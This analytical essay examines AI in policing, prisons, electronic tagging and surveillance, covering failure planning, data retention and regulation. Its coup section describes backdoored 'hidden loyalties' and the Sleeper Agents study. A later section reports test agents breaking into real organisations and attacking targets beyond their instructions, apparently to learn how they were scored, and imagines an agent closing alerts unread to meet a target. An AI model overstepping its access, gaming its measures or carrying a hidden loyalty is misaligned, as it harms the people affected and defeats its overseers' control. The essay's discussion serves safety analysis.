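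The main result is only marginally significant, at the 5% level in some versions of the analysis and the 10% level in others. About a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott. The records come from news reports, so police who suppressed coverage as well as crowds would seem more successful than they were. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted local unrest and that they found similar results for events of different sensitivity. They also say they do not believe China's stability rests mainly on AI.

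Even so, this is direct evidence that the technology helped, and stronger than anything in *Spirals of Delusion*. It doesn't contradict Yang, because censorship software has to interpret what people mean, and they can change how they write, while facial recognition only has to identify who was in the square. The police can then find and warn the people who marched without learning why they did.

Preventing protests may leave the central government less informed. Some scholars argue that reports of local unrest help Beijing discover problems that local officials would rather hide, such as unpaid wages or stolen land. If facial recognition deters a march over unpaid wages, the workers remain unpaid and Beijing receives no report of unrest. A government that gets better at stopping protests can therefore know less about how many people would like to join one.

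### Orders that somebody has to carry out

Beraja and colleagues also found that a year after a police department bought facial recognition, it was hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of its recruits went to desk jobs. Having fewer officers on the street reduces the number of people who can refuse an order there.

Soldiers and police have sometimes decided the outcome by refusing orders. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, many of the soldiers and police sent to parliament carried out their orders half-heartedly, and lawmakers got in and voted to end martial law within hours. The Constitutional Court later credited the quick vote partly to the reluctance of the soldiers and police.

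Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar build on this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research institute Forethought. They worry that people will use AI to seize power, while the better-known fear is that AI systems will seize it for themselves. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) is a long interview about the paper.

The argument starts from the claim that nobody can seize or abuse power alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police, officials and technicians, and each may refuse, delay or warn somebody. If a plot needs 20 commanders and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12% (0.9²⁰). Real commanders watch one another, so one refusal may lead to many, or early signs of success may persuade the rest to obey.

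The next premise is that AI will become able to do these people's jobs. Davidson and his co-authors have in mind systems more broadly capable than humans, including military robots that need no human operator. If such systems replaced 15 of the 20 commanders and always obeyed, the plot would depend on five people, and the chance that all five obeyed would be 59%. Replacing all 20 would remove the check that human refusal provides.

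A police officer may refuse an unlawful order because he owes a duty to the law as well as to his chief, fears prosecution, or has a sister in the crowd. Software will carry out the order unless somebody builds in a rule against unlawful orders and prevents the person in charge from removing it. A head of government might openly insist on systems that obey only him, perhaps by arguing that a security force has to be reliable.

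The paper's most unusual premise is that a system can have a *hidden loyalty*. Someone at the developer, or an intruder, could train it to work normally for the police or army but serve that person at a certain moment. This would be inverted control arranged in advance. Tehran's street cameras similarly served two parties, but they only supplied pictures, whereas an armed system could use force.

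Some laboratory evidence suggests that such loyalties are possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe computer code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The researchers had planted it and knew what to look for. A buyer testing a finished product would not, and even a large number of successful tests would reveal little if none included the event that triggers the change.

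Davidson and his co-authors also warn that a small group might have sole access to AI far better than its rivals' at planning, persuasion, weapons design or hacking. This danger does not require replacing anyone. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. It describes how an attacker might disable some autonomous military systems and take over others during a constitutional crisis. Past coups have succeeded with few troops and good timing, so the attacker would not have to defeat an army.

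### How far the coup argument reaches

This argument is mostly about systems that do not yet exist, because automation is still partial. Police software can pick a face out of a crowd, but an officer still has to stop the person, and the armed launchers and drones in use have human operators. No police force today could make mass arrests with machines alone. But the arithmetic of the 20 commanders suggests that the check weakens with each post a machine takes over, so it would be a mistake to wait for full automation before worrying.

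Critics can also point out that armies, police forces, intelligence services and courts compete, so a plotter who controls one still has to face the others. The United States has roughly 18,000 separate police agencies. This protection is strongest when the agencies buy software from different suppliers. If they all use the same company's software, a hidden loyalty in one product could affect every agency at once, without any agreement among their chiefs. Most American number-plate readers already belong to one supplier's network.

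Machines also need people to charge, repair and update them. Technicians, like soldiers, could refuse to work for a usurper, and they might be harder to replace. But if drones can fly for a week without repairs, a strike would come too late to affect a coup that succeeds or fails in two days. Technicians would have more power over a government that meant to rule by force for years, because it would need them every week.

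Human forces are an unreliable check on repression. People carried out the crackdown in Iran in January 2026, and many soldiers have fired on crowds when ordered to. Software that refused unlawful orders might behave better than a frightened or vengeful unit. Whether automation makes repression easier therefore depends largely on who can change the software's rules and whether anyone else would notice a change.

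The argument is most convincing as a warning about purchases that governments have yet to make. Nobody has documented an AI-enabled coup or a hidden loyalty in a police or military system. But a government that buys thousands of machines before deciding who may command them could find that decision much harder to make afterwards, because whoever already commands them will be able to influence it.

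### Agents that went further than anyone asked

A coup by software needs someone to give the orders, but in recent incidents AI *agents* did things that nobody had ordered. Agents are programs that pursue a goal through many steps, using tools such as a web browser.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In September OpenAI said its agents had probed American government websites, according to the Associated Press. None of these accounts mentions a police or prison system among those affected.

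The incidents suggest that agents in general may pursue a goal through any access they can find, including access nobody meant them to have. The incidents are a poor guide to how often an ordinary office agent would do this, because many of the agents involved had been told to hack something. Britain's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards against hacking switched off, attacked targets outside its instructions in 29.2% of simulated runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier and less capable model, did so in 6.3%.

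Police have begun to use related tools in less sensitive work. In late 2025, Thames Valley Police and the neighbouring Hampshire force introduced Bobbi, an AI assistant that answers non-emergency questions from the public and can pass conversations to staff. 404 Media reported in 2025 that some American forces had bought AI characters that chat with suspects online. A bad answer from either tool could mislead a victim or draw an innocent person into an investigation, but neither unlocks doors or decides whom to arrest.

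The risk grows when an agent can change records or send commands. Suppose a tagging service sends an agent an instruction to clear a backlog of 30,000 alerts, and the agent closes them all without reading them. It has met its target using only the access it was given. A tired employee closing alerts the same way might get through a few hundred in a shift, and a colleague might notice. The agent could finish before the morning staff arrived, leaving the supervisor to find an empty queue.

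## Keeping control: fallbacks, limits on data, and law

Operators can't prevent every fault, break-in or dishonest search, but they can limit in advance how much harm each one does. The right measure depends on the kind of failure. Spare keys help when a prison's doors stop responding, and deleting old records limits what a spy can find. Few operators have tested such measures properly, so most of the evidence comes from individual failures.

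### Choosing how a system fails

Every system behaves in some way when it fails, whether or not anyone chose that behavior. A tag that loses its connection can store its readings until the connection returns. Live facial recognition can stop sending alerts, which means the police miss some arrests but does not lead them to detain an innocent person. Such choices cost much less at the design stage than after installation. Montgomery County benefited from such a choice in 2013, when its jail's outer doors stayed locked even though 500 cell locks had opened.

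If staff can't trust the release dates in a custody database, they must either hold some people too long or free others too soon. Washington State held the affected prisoners until someone had calculated each date by hand, which was feasible because only about one of them was due for release each day. A prison service with hundreds of doubtful dates a day would need many more trained staff, and every delay could keep someone locked up unlawfully.

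A fallback also needs people to run it. The National Audit Office reports that the English tagging service has fewer than 100 "specials", its high-risk group. Visiting them all, at 45 minutes each, would take about 75 hours of staff time, so the 183 specialist probation staff could do it on the first day of an outage. An up-to-date list of their addresses, stored outside the tagging system, would be more useful than a plan to visit all 28,000 wearers.

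Rehearsals mostly require staff time. If four extra officers help run a prison wing with keys for one eight-hour shift every three months, the exercise takes 128 staff hours a year. Wisconsin's probation agents and Connecticut's prison officers both managed for most of a day without their systems, which is encouraging. But neither case shows how much rehearsal helps, because there was no similar agency that hadn't rehearsed to compare them with.

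### Suppliers that can replace each other

England and Wales have two main tagging suppliers, but neither can stand in for the other, because Allied provides the equipment and Serco fits it. The Ministry of Justice consolidated eight supplier contracts into two. HMPPS expected the new contracts and other changes to save about £157 million, and a reserve supplier would use up some of that.

A reserve would also take months to have its full effect. Suppose two companies each monitored 14,000 people and one went bankrupt. If the other could visit 220 people a day, the current number of new orders, it would need 64 days to replace the tags, even if every visit succeeded. At the 62% success rate of early 2026, it would need more than 100 days, and ordinary new orders would have to wait. A second supplier therefore protects well against bankruptcy but not against a twelve-hour outage.

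Contracts can reduce the damage from disputes more cheaply. In South Carolina, a clause could have required the company providing the tracking to continue for 90 days while the two firms argued about money. Monitoring the 144 defendants for 90 days at $15 a day each would have cost about $194,000, which the state could have paid and later tried to recover. The clause would also have needed to bind subcontractors.

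Bankruptcy needs separate planning because a company without money may be unable to keep its promises. After the outsourcing company Carillion collapsed in January 2018, the British government began asking important suppliers for "living wills", plans for keeping services going if the supplier failed. Services continued when Interserve, another large contractor, went into administration in March 2019, but its lenders took over the business the same day, so this was hardly a test of such plans.

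The operator also needs its own usable copy of the data, such as the store that HMPPS now owns, and proof that new equipment works before relying on it. HMPPS found that Serco's case management system and Allied's new alcohol tag fell short of the required standards. Serco admitted that it had introduced a new computer system before fully understanding how the work was done. The National Audit Office recommends robust checks before any future service begins. These checks take time, but they could help avoid another delay like the earlier one of 11 months.

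### Fewer alerts, and a rule for stopping

An operator can keep alerts manageable by setting a limit based on how many its staff can read. If each alert takes one person five minutes, a team of 20 can read 1,920 in an eight-hour shift. If the software sends 3,000, the limit makes managers choose openly between hiring more people, raising a threshold and accepting hasty reading. Raising thresholds helped in Cannes, though how many events were missed as a result is unknown.

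HMPPS planned to remove unnecessary breach notifications in 2026. It was also exploring whether the tagging service could deal with minor breaches itself. That would save probation officers time, but it might give a private company more power over the people it monitors.

Managers also need to measure results. From August 2024 the ministry formally judged Serco on four temporary measures, none of which covered timely attempts to fit tags. HMPPS was tracking the wider figures, but it could not hold Serco to them under the contract. Paying only for results would be unfair to Serco, which can't make people open their doors. The ministry could keep paying for attempts and publish the share of people who have a working tag three days after the order.

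A rule for suspending a system has to allow for chance. Suppose a facial recognition system normally averages five false alerts per 50,000 faces, and the police agree to suspend it if it produces 12 or more. If errors are independent, chance alone would trigger the rule in about one of every 180 batches of 50,000 faces. If the error rate tripled, each batch would have about an 82% chance of triggering it. A lower limit would catch more real problems but cause more needless suspensions.

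Essex Police and several American cities have suspended systems, but only after bad news, and no rule published in advance appears to have required it. A rule agreed in advance would be harder to abandon under pressure. British police chiefs dropped their higher threshold for database searches the month after they ordered it.

An agency could not simply suspend a tagging service that thousands of court orders depend on. It can move staff, take on new cases more slowly or supervise the riskiest people in other ways, but it has to decide when to start these measures.

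### The September deadline

The National Audit Office asked the ministry and HMPPS to establish "comprehensive escalation thresholds and contingency plans" by September 2026, specifying when and how senior leaders should intervene if performance or capacity deteriorated. It also asked them to propose a shared approach to risk and identify the information they needed from partners such as the police. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had already called for clear limits on acceptable risk, according to WiredGov's *Parliamentary Committees and Public Enquiries*.

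A threshold has little effect unless someone has to act when it is crossed. HMPPS already had some thresholds. In November 2024 it set a limit of 400 visits more than three days overdue, and the backlog fell below that the same month, though closer management and new leaders at Serco probably helped more than the limit did. HMPPS was probably over its 15% limit for unmonitored people, yet tagging continued to expand.

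There is no public evidence that the ministry met the September deadline. The auditors asked it to share its approach with partners but did not require publication, so it may have set thresholds privately.

In October, MPs said that hundreds of prisoners released early, including people convicted of stalking and violence, had no tags, according to UA.News' *Hundreds of released prisoners in England and Wales lacked electronic tags*, which relays a Guardian report. A source in the prison and probation service said that someone who leaves without a tag may wait up to a month for one. The justice minister Jake Richards replied that the situation had improved since March. Without published thresholds, outsiders cannot tell whether the government considered the number of untagged people acceptable.

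In November the Ministry of Justice announced in *Thousands more tags to be fitted in prison in major expansion* that the number of prisons fitting tags before release will rise from six to 16 in December, 50 in January and 83 by the end of March. Two London magistrates' courts are also trying out fitting tags before people leave, for three months. These changes should reduce the number of people who leave without a tag, but the service still needs a plan for when too many do.

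Any such plan will also need cooperation from the courts and the police. HMPPS is making one person responsible for its tagging service, but that person will not control either of them. The National Audit Office therefore recommends a senior forum with authority across the whole system. The Public Accounts Committee has opened a follow-up inquiry and plans to question senior officials.

### Thirty days or a year

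The simplest protection against spies and dishonest users is to store less data. A camera that records 3,300 vehicles a day holds 99,000 records if the operator keeps them for 30 days, and about 1.2 million if it keeps them for a year. A thief who copied everything once would get about twelve times as many records with one-year retention.

Existing rules vary by far more than that.

| Limit on keeping plate records | Records held from this camera |
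|---|---|
| Three minutes (New Hampshire, plates that match nothing) | About 7 |
| 21 days (Virginia) | 69,300 |
| 30 days (Flock's default) | 99,000 |
| 12 months (Britain's national system) | 1.2 million |
| 30 months (Georgia) | 3 million |

Longer storage also reveals more about each driver. A commuter who passes the camera twice every working day leaves about 40 records in a month and 460 in a year. A year of records may show a change of job, a long illness or a new relationship.

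Deleting old records protects much less against an intruder who stays. Suppose an intruder copies everything on the first day and then watches for 90 days. He gets 120 days of records from the system with 30-day storage and 455 from the one with yearly storage, which is less than four times as many, compared with twelve times if he had left after the first day. The outsiders with access to Tehran's traffic cameras reportedly watched for years, so a short storage period would hardly have limited what they collected.

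Deleting plate records early means police lose old sightings that might help solve a crime reported late. A force could estimate this loss by recording the age of the plate record in every search that helped a case. If nearly all the useful records were less than two weeks old, keeping records for a year would be hard to defend.

Under New Hampshire's rule, police keep almost no central store of innocent drivers' movements. They can look for a listed car as it passes, but they generally can't search last month's traffic. British police say they likewise delete the facial data of passers-by who match nobody on the watchlist, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. Deletion leaves few faces for a thief to steal, but someone who secretly added a name to the watchlist could still make the police look for that person.

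### Access, separation and independent checks

Congress has passed no general law on police plate readers, so the rules depend on the state and city. Since 2016, California has barred its agencies from sharing plate records with agencies outside the state. Virginia's 2025 law also restricts most sharing across state lines. But California's ban did not stop outside agencies from searching San Francisco's records 1.6 million times, and Dayton's ban on immigration searches failed because nobody put the safeguards in place. In October 2025, California's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon over its sharing of plate records. A setting that blocks outside searches takes effect sooner than a lawsuit, as long as someone checks it after every software change.

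Someone outside the department should also check the searches, since the Milwaukee detective who investigated a colleague's searches was later accused of improper searches himself. If software flags 50 unusual searches a month and each takes ten minutes to compare with the case file, the checks take a little over eight hours a month. Audits in Georgia have led to firings and arrests, which is good evidence that audits find misuse, though not yet that they prevent it.

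Separating networks limits how far an intruder can go. In July 2026, Romania's prison administration had to disconnect its prisons from one another after an attack had begun. The prisoner records survived, but nobody has shown whether that was due to the disconnection or to luck. Permanent separation would have limited the attackers' reach, but it would also have made routine transfers and court appearances by video harder. The failure of the Dutch speed cameras gives operators a reason to check what relies on a connection before cutting it.

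### European limits on live identification

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has restricted live biometric identification by police in public places since February 2025. Police may use it only to search for particular victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start first, but they must ask for approval within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the results. Each country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions.

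Under the Act, police may use the technology only to confirm the identity of people they are specifically looking for. This rule does not bind Britain, but London's standing watchlist of about 17,000 people would be hard to fit within it. The rule does not cover searches of recorded footage, and it does not cover number-plate readers either, because a plate is not biometric data.

Searches of recorded footage instead come under the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems. The people overseeing such a system must understand its limits, watch for automation bias and be able to override it or stop it. Nobody may act on a biometric match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, border and asylum authorities are the most likely to detain someone over a false match, but European or national lawmakers who consider the two-person check disproportionate can exempt them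 from it.

The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. The ban on most live identification already applies, but the Act's two-person check will not apply until that date.

### Britain's unfinished framework

The British government has promised a legal framework for facial recognition and similar technologies, but it is not yet law. The government announced the plan on 4 November 2026, after a consultation that closed in February, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). The framework would give authorised bodies specific powers and duties. A new independent body would take over the existing watchdogs' work and have powers to enforce standards.

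Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that that body could pause deployments, and that police would have to provide independent evidence that their software does not discriminate by age, gender or race. The same article reports that Merseyside Police have held back from facial recognition because of concern over about 300,000 custody photographs. The Information Commissioner's Office has told forces to make sure they are allowed to use the images they search.

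Big Brother Watch calls the plans "woefully weak" and objects that breaking a code of practice may have few legal consequences. The power to pause deployments would address part of this objection, if Parliament grants it and the new body can use it without police agreement. The group also wants expansion to stop until the safeguards exist, but the government plans five times as many live cameras and has proposed using the technology for general immigration enforcement.

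In many of the 13,845 responses to the consultation, respondents argued that the use of such technology should be exceptional, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, says the public broadly supports it. Both could be true, because people who answer consultations often have strong views. The government also surveyed a representative sample of 3,920 adults, which is a better guide to general opinion. But majority support does not settle how the law should treat people the cameras wrongly pick out.

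### Is a human in the loop enough?

Human review is valuable, but it can catch only errors that are visible to the reviewer. Police often cite it in response to concerns about facial recognition, saying that a person checks every match. But during an outage, the screen may show nothing. When an outsider is watching through a camera, the operator's picture still looks normal. A prison officer holding a genuine release paper has no reason to suspect that someone changed the date in the underlying record. Human review mainly helps with wrong alerts, and only if the reviewer has time, independent information and the authority to reject them.

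A correct decision by one person may also change little. Sir Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, said that more than 95% of people arrested for breaching tagging conditions get bail again on the same conditions, UA.News reports. The figure is second-hand, Rowley has an interest in the matter, and the National Audit Office could not verify the underlying police complaint. Courts may have good reasons for granting bail again if most of the breaches were minor, but if they were serious, quicker alerts and more careful officers would achieve little.

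The two-person check in the AI Act is weakened because some wrong faces are more convincing than others, so both reviewers may be fooled by the same ones. Suppose each reviewer accepts 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, 9% will get past both. But if each reviewer independently accepts 60% of the more convincing half and none of the rest, 18% will get past both.

The extra check also rejects some correct matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of them, requiring both to agree loses nearly 10%. That loss may be justified before an arrest at gunpoint, but less so when police are looking for a missing child and could just ask the child's name. The check helps less if the second reviewer sees the first one's answer. It works better if one person compares the faces and the other looks for evidence against the match.
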